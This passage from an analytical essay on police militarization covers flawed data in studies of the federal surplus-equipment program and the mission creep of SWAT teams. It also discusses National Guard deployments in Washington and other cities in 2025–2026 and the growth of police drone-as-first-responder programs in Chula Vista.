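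If a department received ten rifles in 2007 and returned them in 2012, they would not appear on a list of 2014 holdings. A researcher using that list would treat the department as if it had never had rifles, and would count its crime figures for those five years as evidence of how departments do without them. If another department received its rifles from a neighbor in 2013, they would appear with the wrong history.

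Eldes and Lowande counted fourteen published or working papers from 2015 to 2019 on the program's effects. Seven directly cited data obtained by news organizations and treated it as more or less accurate. Delehanty and colleagues used one such file, from The Washington Post.

In *Police demilitarization and violent crime* (2020), Lowande used 3.8 million archived inventory records to measure how much was missing. The Defense Logistics Agency began saving its quarterly inventories in late 2014, so Lowande could follow individual items from one quarter to the next. About one weapon in five left a department's inventory within five years. In a typical quarter, more than 15,000 controlled items disappeared from inventories and more than 4,000 were added, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020).

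Lowande found that equipment's disappearance from the records was related to policing outcomes such as crime. This is a more serious problem than random gaps, which would mostly make real effects harder to detect. A department might give up its rifles because crime had fallen, for example, or replace them because crime had risen. A researcher with only the 2014 list could then find an effect that did not exist, or miss one that did. The economists' statistical methods addressed why police requested equipment, but could not recover data on equipment that had already left the records.

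Nobody can fully repair the older data, because the federal government did not keep its inventories from before 2014 and many police departments have limited records of their own. Eldes and Lowande, who were trying to reconstruct the history for Michigan, thought we would probably never know exactly what military equipment police had held over the previous fifteen years.

### How county totals can mislead

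Both economics papers also compared counties, although the equipment goes to police departments, and a county may contain many of them. *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment to local police* (Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) showed why this error matters. In a hypothetical county with one city and one suburb, for example, only the suburb's police might receive military equipment.

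| | Equipment received | Crimes before | Crimes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | No | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Suburb | Yes | 100 | 105 | +5% |
| County total | Yes | 1,100 | 1,005 | −8.6% |

Crime rose in the one place that had the equipment and fell only in the city, where something else must have caused the drop. A researcher who has only the bottom row sees a county that received equipment and had 8.6% less crime, and could wrongly conclude that the equipment reduced crime. Statisticians call it an ecological fallacy to draw a conclusion about the parts of a group from figures for the whole.

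The error can also make the equipment look worse than it is. If the city's crime had risen for unrelated reasons, the suburb's new truck would have appeared to cause the increase. A real benefit in the suburb could go undetected because the city's crime total is so much larger.

Gunderson and colleagues first repeated the two economics papers' analyses with the 2014 data and got the original results, according to Emory University's *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds*. When they switched to newer records for individual agencies, the fall in crime that the papers had reported disappeared. These better records existed because the Obama administration had tightened the program's reporting rules, requiring quarterly inventories and routine audits. The rules were among the restrictions that the Justice Department used the two papers to argue against.

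Mummolo, in *Re-evaluating police militarization*, a commentary on the work of both Gunderson and Lowande, concluded that evidence for the benefits of militarization largely disappears once researchers deal with these faults. This seems right. The newer records show that the published evidence for an effect on crime is unreliable, but because they cover later years than the original papers did, they cannot rule out an effect between 2006 and 2012.

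County crime figures also have gaps. *County-Level SRS Data*, a chapter in a guide to FBI crime statistics, describes missing data as a major problem and notes that economists use the figures more than criminologists do. Bove and Gavrilova checked whether this affected their results by keeping only counties where every agency had fully reported its crimes. They lost almost half their observations but still found falls in robbery, assault and vehicle theft. This answers one objection to the crime figures but does not resolve the problem of the missing equipment.

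### The 2015 recall as a natural experiment

Lowande also found a better way to test the effect of equipment. When the Obama administration recalled certain items after the 2015 order, several hundred departments had to give something up, regardless of local crime. Others kept similar equipment because of distinctions that had little to do with local policing. The administration recalled tracked armored vehicles, for example, but allowed wheeled ones. Researchers call this a natural experiment because an outside decision divides similar groups in a way that resembles random assignment.

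Lowande compared the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that violent crimes fell from 200 to 190 in the departments that returned equipment and from 300 to 285 in those that kept it. Crime fell by 5% in both groups, so the recall would appear to have made no difference. The method assumes that crime in the two groups would have followed similar trends without the recall, even if it started at different levels.

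The real comparison showed negligible or undetectable effects on violent crime and on officer safety, which Lowande measured by officer deaths and assaults on officers. This is the strongest evidence available on whether departments need the equipment to protect the public and their officers, as police chiefs argue. Mummolo's separate study of SWAT teams also found no detectable benefit to public or officer safety.

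However, the recall was small and mostly removed bayonets, and few people would expect their loss to affect robbery rates. Departments kept their rifles. Lowande concludes only that the results give no sign that federal reforms on a similar scale would bring the dangers the program's supporters predict. Recalling every rifle might have different effects.

Taking equipment away may also not undo the effects of supplying it. By the time of the recall, a department could have spent years forming a tactical team, training it and getting used to sending it out. The department would still have the team after losing the vehicle, and it might buy another vehicle, as Brunswick's police chief later proposed. The recall is therefore a good test of whether police need the equipment, but a weaker test of whether receiving it changed them.

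### Officer safety and the type of equipment

The recall comparison also combined different kinds of equipment, and armor and weapons may have different effects. In *The Risks of Operational Militarization*, Carriere and Encinosa (2017) compared monthly assaults on officers with the surplus equipment that police in each state had acquired. In one of their models, each hundred items of armor was associated with about 7% fewer assaults that injured an officer, while weapons had almost no association. Each hundred items of what they call operational equipment, mostly cameras, night-vision goggles and audio-visual devices, was associated with about 4% more such assaults.

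The result for armor is easy to believe, since armor is designed to protect the wearer. The result for cameras is harder to explain. The study suggests that people may resent surveillance as an invasion of privacy, but it did not test this. It also has the county problem on a larger scale: a single state can contain hundreds of police departments, so the officers who received the goggles may not be the ones people assaulted. The effects appeared only in the analysis of accumulated purchases, which would not account for items police had since returned or destroyed.

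### What the faults mean for the findings on killings

The data faults also weaken the studies that found more killings. The University of Michigan makes this point in its account of Lowande's work, although the Justice Department had relied only on the studies with favorable results. Delehanty and colleagues used the 2014 equipment records and county totals. If a sheriff's office received a truck and a city police officer in the same county shot someone, their data would count the two events as evidence that military equipment leads to more killings.

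Lawson's study avoids part of this. It uses the quarterly inventories that the agency began to save in 2014 and keeps each police agency separate. But it mostly compares departments with each other instead of following each one as its equipment changes. It also measures violent crime for the whole county, so a violent city in a peaceful county looks less violent than it is. If such cities have both more equipment and more police shootings, the study will overstate the equipment's effect.

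*Fatal outcomes of militarization* (2021), a later reanalysis, shows how fragile these results are. It tested the relationship between equipment and killings by municipal police agencies twice, using equipment records from 2011 to 2014, first with the raw data and then after cleaning. Cleaning meant separating military items from ordinary goods and checking which deaths in Fatal Encounters involved police force. In the raw data, agencies with more valuable equipment killed slightly fewer people. In the cleaned data that relationship disappeared, but agencies with a larger number of items killed somewhat more. This second relationship also disappeared in separate analyses of agencies of different sizes.

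Lawson had found the opposite pattern, in which the value of the equipment predicted deaths but the number of items did not. If more equipment led to more killings, the result should not depend so much on how researchers measure the equipment. Both findings probably arise because large departments have more equipment and more fatal encounters. The reanalysis is also not a reliable test in its own right, because cleaning the data could not restore records of equipment that had left the inventories before 2014.

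The evidence that equipment does not increase killings is no better. Bove and Gavrilova, and Harris and colleagues, found no effect on the number of offenders killed. But *Fatal outcomes of militarization* points out that the FBI database they name as their source covers the deaths of officers, not suspects. It is unclear what the two papers measured, so neither is sound evidence that military equipment is harmless.

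Deaths may be the wrong outcome for testing the tool-use hypothesis because they are rare. At the average rate in Lawson's data, an agency would kill one person about every thirteen years. A department could start sending an armored truck to routine search warrants and frighten hundreds of families without the change showing up in a study of killings. To detect such a change, researchers would need to know how often police use the equipment and for what, but the federal inventories show only which agencies have it.

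### Research since 2021

A randomized experiment would avoid many of these problems, but nobody is likely to assign armored trucks to American towns at random. The nearest equivalent is a Colombian trial of soldiers rather than equipment. *Military Policing Exacerbates Crime and Human Rights Abuses* reports that researchers in Cali, one of the country's most violent cities, randomly chose blocks in high-crime areas for repeated, intensive military patrols. The patrols had little or no effect on crime while they lasted, and crime was higher on those blocks in the weeks afterwards. There was also some evidence of more human rights abuses, apparently committed mainly by police officers rather than soldiers.

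The trial is good evidence against the idea that a military presence reliably deters crime, which was Bove and Gavrilova's explanation for their results. It is much weaker evidence about equipment, because soldiers on patrol bring their own training, orders and reputation, most of which a police officer in a surplus vest would not share.

The Policing Project's *The 1033 program and Police militarization*, written with researchers from Emory University and the National Police Foundation, finds that ending the surplus program would not curtail police militarization. This is consistent with the fact that towns that had previously relied on surplus have bought new BearCats. Such purchases also make it harder to compare departments by their surplus alone, since a department with no surplus rifles may have bought plenty of its own.

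It is still unknown whether military weapons make police shootings more common. The Institute for Firearm Injury Prevention's *Does providing military weaponry to law enforcement agencies increase officer-involved shootings?* lists a project on this question by Lowande and Heonuk Ha as active for 2025–2026. They plan to extend the existing inventory data and use the rule changes under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden to isolate the effect of the weapons. The recall study took the same approach, but it used only one policy change and did not examine police shootings.

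The data may soon get worse, however, because police are starting to own some of their surplus small arms outright. If those weapons drop out of the public inventory, as ordinary goods do, researchers will no longer be able to see which departments have them.

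## Emergency units given routine enforcement work

Some police agencies record each time they send out a specialist unit and why, so these records show daily use better than equipment inventories do. Police chiefs first justified SWAT ("special weapons and tactics") teams, which have military-style weapons and training, as a response to hostage-takings and snipers. By 1995, about three-quarters of the teams' call-outs in larger US departments were to serve warrants, mostly in drug raids.

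### How an emergency unit acquires routine work

A town has to train and equip a siege team in advance, and it pays for the team whether or not anyone takes a hostage that year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team costs $500,000 a year and handles ten emergencies, or $50,000 for each. If the commander also sends it on ninety drug searches, the cost per call-out falls to $5,000. This makes the budget much easier for the commander to defend, even though the town is no better protected against sieges.

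Officers who rarely deploy also get out of practice. A drug dealer may well have a gun, so sending the best-trained officers to the door can look like simple caution. Each department decides for itself what counts as "high-risk" work, so commanders can widen a team's duties without a town council vote. A police force can become more coercive in this way even if nobody involved wants it to.

It is plausible that commanders sent emergency teams on routine work because the teams were idle, but this is hard to prove, since few commanders would write down that reason. A new demand, such as a campaign against drugs, might have drawn the teams into routine work even if they had been busy. Both explanations could be true if drug policy created work that idle teams had time to do.

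### The spread of SWAT teams

Police in Los Angeles began training SWAT teams in the late 1960s. According to International Business Times' *SWAT Teams Increasingly Militarized, Target Minority Families For Drug Raids*, they wanted a unit resembling special forces that could quell riots and end hostage situations safely. The teams' original purpose therefore included riot control as well as rescue.

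The first comprehensive national figures on SWAT teams come from *Militarizing American Police* (Kraska and Kappeler, 1997). Its survey went out in early 1996 to 690 police agencies that served at least 50,000 people and had at least 100 officers, and 79% replied. About 59% of the responding departments had a team in 1982, and 89% had one by 1995. Among departments serving only 25,000 to 50,000 people, where sieges must be rarer still, the share with a team rose from 31% in 1985 to 69% in 1995.

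The teams also became much busier. In the early 1980s the average team went out about 13 times a year, and by 1995 that average had quadrupled. In the 193 departments that had a team throughout and supplied figures for every year, call-outs rose by 538%. The departments reported these figures themselves, some of them for events fifteen years earlier, but errors of memory are unlikely to explain a rise that large.

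Emergencies account for little of the growth. The departments reported 25,201 call-outs in 1995, about 51 per team, and 76% of them were for warrant work. Nine or ten per team were for hostages or barricaded suspects, fewer than the 13 call-outs of all kinds that a typical team made in the early 1980s.

Kraska and Kappeler also telephoned 81 of the departments. Roughly 10% of the teams had kept to their original purpose. Nearly all the others said their work had changed because the drug war of the late 1980s required officers to serve far more search warrants. Most teams took on this work enthusiastically. Police don't control how often hostage-takings happen, but they can find as many drug users and small dealers as they have time to look for, and many teams were conducting 200 to 700 raids a year. Several commanders said that money seized in raids sometimes paid for new equipment.

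The interviews therefore support the drug-policy explanation more directly than the idle-team explanation. The survey's findings on patrols are better evidence that teams were idle. More than a fifth of the departments that answered the question used their SWAT team to patrol high-crime areas, though no backlog of warrants required it. One Midwestern department serving 75,000 people patrolled in a military armored carrier that it called a "peace-keeper". Another commander said the team dealt with "illegal parking, loud music, bums, neighbor troubles". A team that handles such minor complaints probably has spare time. Some other commanders were shocked to hear about patrols in full tactical gear, and one called them "operationally stupid".

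Later counts show much the same pattern as the 1995 survey. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained 818 SWAT incident reports from 2011 and 2012 through public records requests to twenty police departments in eleven states. According to JURIST's *ACLU report criticizes increased police militarization* (2014), 79% of the incidents were for search warrants and 7% were for hostage, barricade or active-shooter calls. Drug searches alone made up 62%, according to The Nation's *SWAT Teams Armed With Military Equipment Spend Most of Their Time*.

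The ACLU campaigns against militarized policing, and its sample of twenty departments can't represent thousands. But Mummolo (2018), in *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime*, found that serving warrants made up an even higher share of SWAT deployments in complete records from Maryland. A state law, since expired, required every police agency there to record each deployment and the reason for it.

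| Deployments covered | Number | Warrants | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger US departments, 1995 | 25,201 | 76% (all high-risk warrants) | 17% (hostages and barricades) |
| Twenty departments, 2011–2012 | 818 | 79% (search warrants) | 7% (hostages, barricades and active shooters) |
| All Maryland agencies, fiscal years 2010–2014 | About 8,200 | 91% (search warrants) | 5% (barricades) |

The Maryland teams went out more than four times a day on average. They forced entry in 68% of deployments and made an arrest in 64%, so more than a third ended without one. Officers fired shots in 1.2%, or about 100 deployments, and someone died in about 0.1%. Mummolo notes that indiscriminate violence was less common than some anecdotes suggest. For most households, the more likely harm was a broken door and armed officers in the home.

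### What the teams do for safety and public support

Mummolo also tested police administrators' claim that SWAT teams reduce violent crime and protect officers. The study followed about 9,000 US agencies through 2000, 2004 and 2008, and about 29% of them gained or lost a team in that period. It compared each agency with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between places such as a violent city and a quiet suburb. Those differences weakened much of the research on surplus equipment.

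In the simpler analysis, gaining a team was associated with 6.5% more violent crime. When Mummolo allowed each agency to have its own trend, the estimate fell to 4.3% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates for officers killed were close to zero, and assaults on officers showed no sign of falling.

Mummolo then checked whether Maryland agencies had less crime in months when they deployed their teams more often. A 10% increase in deployments was associated with changes of less than 1% in violent crime and in assaults on officers. The results were similar when Mummolo counted only barricade calls. When larger agencies were given more weight, more deployments were associated with small falls in assaults on officers, so the data don't entirely rule out a benefit to officers.

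These results are good evidence against the claim that SWAT teams deter crime, but much weaker evidence about whether a team is useful in a siege. If a team saves two hostages in ten years, its town's annual violent crime rate will hardly change. Mummolo accepts that teams are arguably necessary for violent emergencies and suggests they could be restricted to those with little or no loss of safety. Since nine in ten Maryland deployments were for search warrants, this restriction would end most of the teams' work. Officers would still have to serve some warrants on armed suspects, and we can't tell from average crime rates how much riskier that would be without a team.

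The Maryland records also show that, in the areas policed by three large agencies, the teams were deployed to Black neighborhoods more often than crime rates alone would predict. A zip code whose Black share of the population was a tenth higher (22% instead of 20%, for example) had about 11% more deployments per resident, after adjusting for crime, unemployment, education and income. The pattern was not statistically significant across whole counties once Mummolo made similar adjustments, and the correlation doesn't show why police chose those addresses.

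Mummolo studied public opinion with two survey experiments, of 1,566 and 4,465 people. Everyone read the same short news article about a police chief who wanted a larger budget, with a randomly chosen photograph. Some people saw five officers in ordinary uniform, and others saw officers with body armor, rifles and an armored vehicle. In the larger survey, the armored vehicle photograph lowered support for police funding by about two points on a 100-point scale, and support for more patrols in the reader's own neighborhood by about three. It also made the city seem slightly more dangerous.

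The effects were small and were similar for Black and white readers, although Black readers began with much less confidence in the police. Photographs without an armored vehicle had no repeatable effect. Readers' comments suggest that some opposed the budget increase because the department already looked well funded, a reasonable inference that needn't mean they had lost trust in the police. Still, these experiments provide no evidence that visible armor reassures the public.

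### The National Guard in American cities

The National Guard is a part-time military force whose members typically train one weekend a month and two weeks a year. Governors normally command their states' units and call them out for floods, fires and civil unrest. The president can also take command of Guard units, or "federalize" them, for national defense or in certain domestic emergencies.

Speed is a more likely reason than idleness for the Guard's move into city policing. A president can put 2,000 uniformed people on the streets within days, while a police department would need years to recruit and train that many officers. Idleness is a poor explanation because most Guard members have civilian jobs and cost far more when deployed than when at home.

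In 2025 President Trump sent, or tried to send, National Guard troops to Los Angeles, Portland, Chicago and Washington, D.C. Outside the capital, the administration relied on section 12406 of title 10 of the US Code. According to SCOTUSblog, this section lets the president federalize the Guard when there is an invasion or rebellion, or the danger of either, or when the president cannot execute federal law "with the regular forces."

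The administration said it needed troops in the Chicago area to stop violence against immigration agents. Two lower courts rejected its claim that the protests amounted to a rebellion or the danger of one, GBH (2025) reported. On 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to keep the deployment blocked while the case continued. The majority concluded that the phrase "regular forces" in the law probably means the regular US military, according to Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025). On that reading, the president can use this provision only in situations where regular soldiers could legally enforce the law.

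Those situations are rare because the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law, generally bars federal troops from domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. The president had not invoked any statute that makes an exception, so the Supreme Court found that the government had "failed to identify a source of authority" for the military to execute the laws in Illinois (quoted in Richardson, 2025, *Supreme Court Won't Let Trump Deploy National Guard in Illinois*). The ruling was preliminary and left open what a president could do under a different statute. In October 2026 a federal appeals court went further and held that the Los Angeles federalization had been illegal (Somin, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*).

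Washington is legally different because it is a federal district with no governor. The city's attorney general sued over the National Guard deployment there, arguing that it illegally used the military for domestic law enforcement. District Judge Jia Cobb largely agreed in November 2025. She accepted that the president may protect federal property and operations, but found that he had no power to use the D.C. Guard for general crime control or to bring in troops from other states for it. An appeals court paused the ruling in December, saying that the president might have a "unique power" in the capital, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026). The judges opened an October 2026 hearing by asking the government whether that power had any limits, according to Arab News' *Appeals court judges question the government about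 Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026). The case was still pending in early November 2026.

The National Guard deployment in Washington, DC, began in August 2025 with about 2,000 troops, grew to about 5,000 in the summer of 2026, and is now set to end in January 2029. In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved boats and 60 vehicles for the patrols, including Humvees and marked police cars (Parks, 2026, *Hegseth expands National Guard patrols in DC with military vehicles and boats*). The troops' duties have ranged from patrols and traffic control to clearing homeless encampments and "beautification". They could detain people but had to leave arrests to the police.

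Trump announced the deployment as a crime-fighting mission, so the change of purpose was obvious, and in Siegel's terms it was a mission leap. The extensions that followed look more like drift, because they turned a response to a supposed emergency into a standing arrangement. The law professor Margaret Hu, quoted by ABC News, said some argue that a deployment with no clear end has no emergency to justify it.

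### What the deployment did to crime in Washington

Crime in Washington was already falling when the troops arrived, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate their effect. In *Washington, D.C.'s crime decline and its lessons for American policing*, written for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Battistin, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the deployment's effect from the existing decline. For each city block and week, they compared crime with that block's average for the same week in 2022–2024. The typical block had 0.10 fewer crimes a week than that average before the deployment and 0.24 fewer afterwards. The difference of 0.14 is about 24% of the 2025 average of 0.60, and no similar drop appeared in August of the three earlier years.

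When they divided crime by type, the break appeared in car crime and other property crime but not in robbery or other violent crime. They therefore describe the result as a 24% fall in property crime with no measurable effect on violent crime. But the 24% is measured against all reported crime, so if violent crime didn't change, property crime must have fallen by slightly more.

Battistin and colleagues attribute this to where the troops stood, which was mostly in busy commercial and tourist areas, where visible uniforms can put off a thief, and not in the neighborhoods with the most violence. That seems right but incomplete, because other federal agents were also working in the city. According to PBS's *The effectiveness and cost of the National Guard deployment in D.C.*, the White House credits the Guard together with a task force of 20 law enforcement agencies, which it says made 16,000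 arrests in a year. Battistin and colleagues checked that the city's own police had not changed where they patrolled, but that doesn't rule out an effect from the federal agents.

Their data on gunfire also complicate the finding on violence. Detections by the city's acoustic sensors fell by about 45% after the deployment, then partly recovered. The researchers suggest that the troops discouraged casual gunfire that seldom injured anyone. That would fit both results, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

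Each Guard member cost about $607 a day, against roughly $384 for a city police officer, and the first five months of the deployment cost about $185 million. Battistin and colleagues conclude that this was more than the reduction in property crime was worth. They also estimate that the same money spent on ordinary police would have produced about $2.2 billion in benefits, but this figure is not credible because most of it comes from preventing some 140 murders. At the rate they report for late 2025, about one murder a month per 100,000 residents, a city of roughly 700,000 would have fewer than 100 murders a year. Their conclusion that the Guard was poor value doesn't depend on the comparison with police.

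### Whether the methods came home from abroad

In *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), the economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall offer a broader explanation for the militarization of police, the "boomerang effect." A government that intervenes abroad faces weaker limits there than at home, since foreigners can't vote it out and can rarely sue. Its agents can therefore experiment with ways of controlling people. Some become skilled at it, their organizations adapt to reward those skills, and new tools become cheaper. When the intervention ends, the people and tools return, and some end up in domestic policing.

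SWAT is one of their main cases. They trace the Los Angeles team partly to John Nelson, a police officer and former Marine who had served in Vietnam. Nelson took the idea to Daryl Gates, who later became the city's police chief.

The sociologist Julian Go describes an earlier example in *The Imperial Origins of American Policing* (2020). Go found that in the early twentieth century, after the US had conquered the Philippines, American police departments borrowed tactics and forms of organization from the colonial army. They often did so through veterans such as August Vollmer, who ran the police in Berkeley, California. These veterans drew analogies between colonial subjects and racial minorities at home, which explains why a police chief would think a method for fighting insurgents suited an American city. Go presents this process as one of several possible routes to militarization.

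In *Badges Without Borders* (2019), the historian Stuart Schrader describes police methods moving in both directions between the United States and other countries, so that it is often impossible to say where a method started. During the Cold War, the US government sent police experts to train foreign forces against communist insurgency. Much of what they taught had begun as American police practice, and some of the same people then shaped the federal response to unrest at home.

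The rival explanation is that domestic drug policy and local politics drove the change. Kraska and Kappeler's survey allows a rough test, because the two explanations predict different timing. Most of the larger departments with a team formed it in the 1970s, when veterans were returning from Vietnam, which fits Coyne and Hall's theory. But the teams went out only about once a month until the mid-1980s. Raids surged a decade after the Vietnam War ended, at the same time as the drug war.

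The work of SWAT teams appears to have changed little after a decade of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. In the ACLU's figures for 2011 and 2012, as in the 1995 figures, roughly four in five deployments were to serve warrants, mostly in searches for drugs. The two samples are too different for an exact comparison, but they show no sign of a new kind of mission. This also suggests that foreign wars do not determine what SWAT teams do.

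There is still strong evidence of a military connection. In the 1995 figures, 46% of the teams were training with active-duty experts in special operations, and some respondents named the Navy SEALs or the Army Rangers. Coyne and Hall can fairly cite this as a case of military skills passing to the police. But Kraska and Kappeler trace much of the cross-training to joint task forces that the first Bush administration set up for the drug war, so a domestic policy had brought the military and police together.

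Local politics also explains differences between cities that foreign wars can't, since every American city lived through the same wars. About a tenth of the teams in Kraska and Kappeler's survey kept to their original purpose. Seven departments had sharply reduced their raids after teams killed or wounded innocent people or officers shot one another by mistake, though the chiefs described these cuts as temporary.

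The boomerang theory explains well what SWAT teams look like and how they train, while drug policy better explains how often they are deployed and whose homes they raid. Neither is sufficient alone, because the police chiefs Go describes were borrowing from the army decades before the drug war, and without SWAT teams, ordinary detectives would have carried out the drug raids.

Methods from abroad had little influence on the Guard deployments. The troops in Washington directed traffic and stood in train stations, and the decision to send them was political. State politics has also reduced their numbers. By late September 2026, 11 states had withdrawn their troops (Brown, 2026, *Nearly 3,000 Guard Troops Remain in D.C. as Louisiana Sends More*). After the November elections, D.C. councilmember Brooke Pinto asked five incoming governors to bring home another 628 troops (Blair, 2026, *Brooke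 Pinto calls on 5 incoming governors to withdraw 628 National Guard*).

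## Police drones, from emergency calls to routine observation

In a drone as first responder (DFR) program, police launch a camera drone, often from a rooftop, so that it reaches an emergency call before officers do. Sending a SWAT team to a noise complaint would tie up a truck and several officers, but a drone needs one officer at a desk, so police can send it to almost anything. The police in Chula Vista, California, a city of about 267,000 people near the Mexican border, started the first such program in October 2018. Much of the evidence on these programs comes from Chula Vista because its police publish a map and a short explanation of each flight.

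### One flight, step by step

According to the Chula Vista Police Department's web page *Drone Program*, software called Live911 lets a teleoperator, an officer at headquarters, hear a 911 call live and launch a drone while the caller is still talking. Government Technology's *Drone Cops* reports that the teleoperator alone decides whether to launch, although patrol officers can also request a drone. When the teleoperator decides, the police often can't tell whether anyone has committed a crime.

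The drone climbs to 200 or 300 feet and flies over whatever lies between the rooftop and the caller. This is the first step at which it can film people who have nothing to do with the call, because DFR drones record along their whole route (Karp, 2026, *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*). Departments try to limit this filming with rules about where the camera points. In UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, a police spokesperson says operators may not point the camera down unless the drone is directly over the call.

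Earlier descriptions of the rule differ slightly. A former member of a city task force, writing in CalMatters (2024), recalled a senior officer's assurance that the drone tilted its camera upward. A sergeant told Government Technology that the camera faced the horizon by default on the return trip. A level camera at that height misses the yard directly below but can still film rooftops and windows farther away, so the rule reduces incidental filming without eliminating it.

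Once the drone is over the scene, the teleoperator uses a powerful zoom lens and streams the video to officers' phones. The camera also records anyone nearby, and people usually don't notice the drone, the sergeant said. Department policy forbids operators from intentionally recording places where people can reasonably expect privacy, except with a warrant or in an emergency. The rule doesn't cover neighbors who are recorded incidentally. San Francisco police footage that leaked in 2026 shows several such people, according to The Appeal's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*. In one video, a drone responding to a report of a prowler hovers over a young person wearing headphones on a roof.

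How long police keep drone footage of bystanders varies by place. In Illinois, they must generally delete it after 24 hours, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Minnesota allows seven days if the footage isn't part of an active investigation. In Chula Vista, the local station CBS 8 reported, police keep footage that doesn't involve a crime for 90 days, most evidence for two to five years, and homicide evidence permanently. Government Technology instead gives a range of 30 days to three years for the city.

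Police can also use a stored recording for a purpose unrelated to the original call. An investigator could review video of a welfare check to see who was on the street that afternoon, which would be function creep even without another flight. Chula Vista says it doesn't feed drone data into facial recognition or license plate systems. But when the city fought to keep its footage from the public, the Los Angeles County Police Chiefs' Association supported it by arguing that departments could combine such data with other cameras and facial recognition. Chula Vista's flight records contain no example of this.

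### From tactical drones to rooftop launches

Police drones had purposes beyond rescue from the start. Chula Vista formed a committee to study them in December 2015 and began flying them in the summer of 2017 to support tactical operations. Searching for missing people was one of several other listed uses. The San Diego County sheriff had deployed four drones in 2016 without telling the public, according to inewsource, a local investigative newsroom.

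The DFR program had a different aim, which was to give officers more information before they met someone in crisis. In September 2016, an officer in a nearby city was involved in the fatal shooting of a man during a mental health call, and protests followed. *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020), the Chula Vista Police Department's entry for a policing award, says Chula Vista's police leaders then looked for ways to provide that information. A helicopter would have cost millions to buy and about $1,000 an hour to run. The entry describes drones as air support that, unlike a helicopter, was cheap enough to use on "routine" calls.

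If that account is right, Chula Vista police planned to send drones to minor disturbances rather than gradually expanding their use. But the entry dates from 2020, when the department already knew how it was using the drones. Its website describes the launch as a response to "emergency incidents" such as crimes in progress and fires, and the spokesperson said in 2026, "We only use them for high-priority calls". A resident who had heard only those descriptions could reasonably feel misled after seeing the flight logs.

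Federal aviation rules were the main limit on growth because they normally require a pilot to keep the drone in sight. In May 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Chula Vista's police fly drones up to three miles from the launch site instead of one, which made the area they could reach nine times larger. In March 2021 the agency let them launch from anywhere in the city.

Other departments applied for similar waivers, and in April 2025 the FAA made them much quicker to get. Lipton (2026) reports in the EFF article *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* that more than 1,000 public safety agencies received one between then and February 2026. The FAA had granted 976 waivers in the previous seven years. One agency can hold several waivers, so those 976 probably went to fewer agencies, and the increase may be larger than it looks.

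These counts don't fully agree. Karp reports that the FAA approved 410 waivers in the first two months, bringing the total to about 1,400, which fits the figure of 976. But Police1, a trade site for police, counts just over 50 DFR waivers from 2018 to 2024, perhaps because it includes only a narrower type.

A waiver allows an agency to run a drone as first responder (DFR) program, but doesn't mean it has one. The list of agencies with waivers includes fire departments, as well as some police departments that have not yet launched a program. In early 2026, Flock Safety, one of the main vendors, had DFR contracts with 85 police departments.

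### Why one more flight costs so little

Comparing San Diego with Chula Vista shows how much the launch system affects drone use. San Diego police reported 43 drones and Chula Vista police reported 46, though both departments say many of these are retired. San Diego has about four times as many people but no DFR program. The San Diego Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Unit Annual Report FY2026* (2026) lists 135 operations in the year to June 2026, while Chula Vista was flying about 2,700 missions a year over roughly the same period. An "operation" may include several flights, so the two counts aren't quite comparable, but that probably doesn't explain a twentyfold gap.

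Chula Vista's drone program costs about $1.5 million a year to run, or roughly $550 per mission. Most of that cost is probably fixed, because the city pays its pilots for the whole shift whether or not they fly. Each additional flight costs little more than wear on the aircraft and video storage.

Automation lowers the cost further by reducing the staff needed for each flight. Early programs typically needed a pilot at a desk and an observer on the roof. At the end of 2024, the FAA let police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, fly without the observer, according to Government Technology's *FAA Flexible Drone Waivers Offer Boost for First Responders*. Chula Vista now also has a drone that launches from a box, flies to its destination and returns by itself. Flock Safety's director of DFR strategy told Karp that one person could run several drones in different places.

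Vendors often lease the whole system for an annual fee. *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026), a presentation to the Police Accountability Board in Berkeley, California, describes a program proposed by the city's police whose lease and radar would cost $277,000 a year once it was running. If the fee doesn't depend on use, the cost per mission falls from $277 at 1,000 missions a year to about $55 at 5,000. A police chief defending the budget then has a reason to find more work for the drones, just as a commander does with an idle SWAT team.

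Donations can spare police the initial cost of a drone program. The manufacturer Skydio gave Chula Vista four drones in 2019 and gave away nearly 100 more under a Covid-19 program in 2020, according to Voice of San Diego. A cryptocurrency company donated $9.4 million for the San Francisco center that runs the city's drones. EFF's Beryl Lipton points out that donations can also bypass local approval rules, because many of them apply only when a city spends its own money.

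Still, police don't always use the drones they buy. Police in Oceanside, north of San Diego, spent about $235,000 of grant money on a tethered drone for watching large events and then hardly flew it. Their chief told inewsource, "I actually wish that we would've never purchased that thing."

### What Chula Vista's drones are sent to

Chula Vista's drones attended about 1,000 calls in 2019 and 4,600 in 2023, or 5% of all the department's calls that year. Drone use then fell, from about 360 missions a month between March 2022 and July 2024 to about 230 a month between July 2024 and May 2026, based on the department's running totals of 10,000, 20,000 and 25,000 missions at those dates (Chula Vista Police Department, 2026). The sergeant quoted by Government Technology said the department had cut back on some types of call because of privacy concerns. Few cases in the literature on mission creep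 include such a decline, and this one happened while each flight was getting easier.

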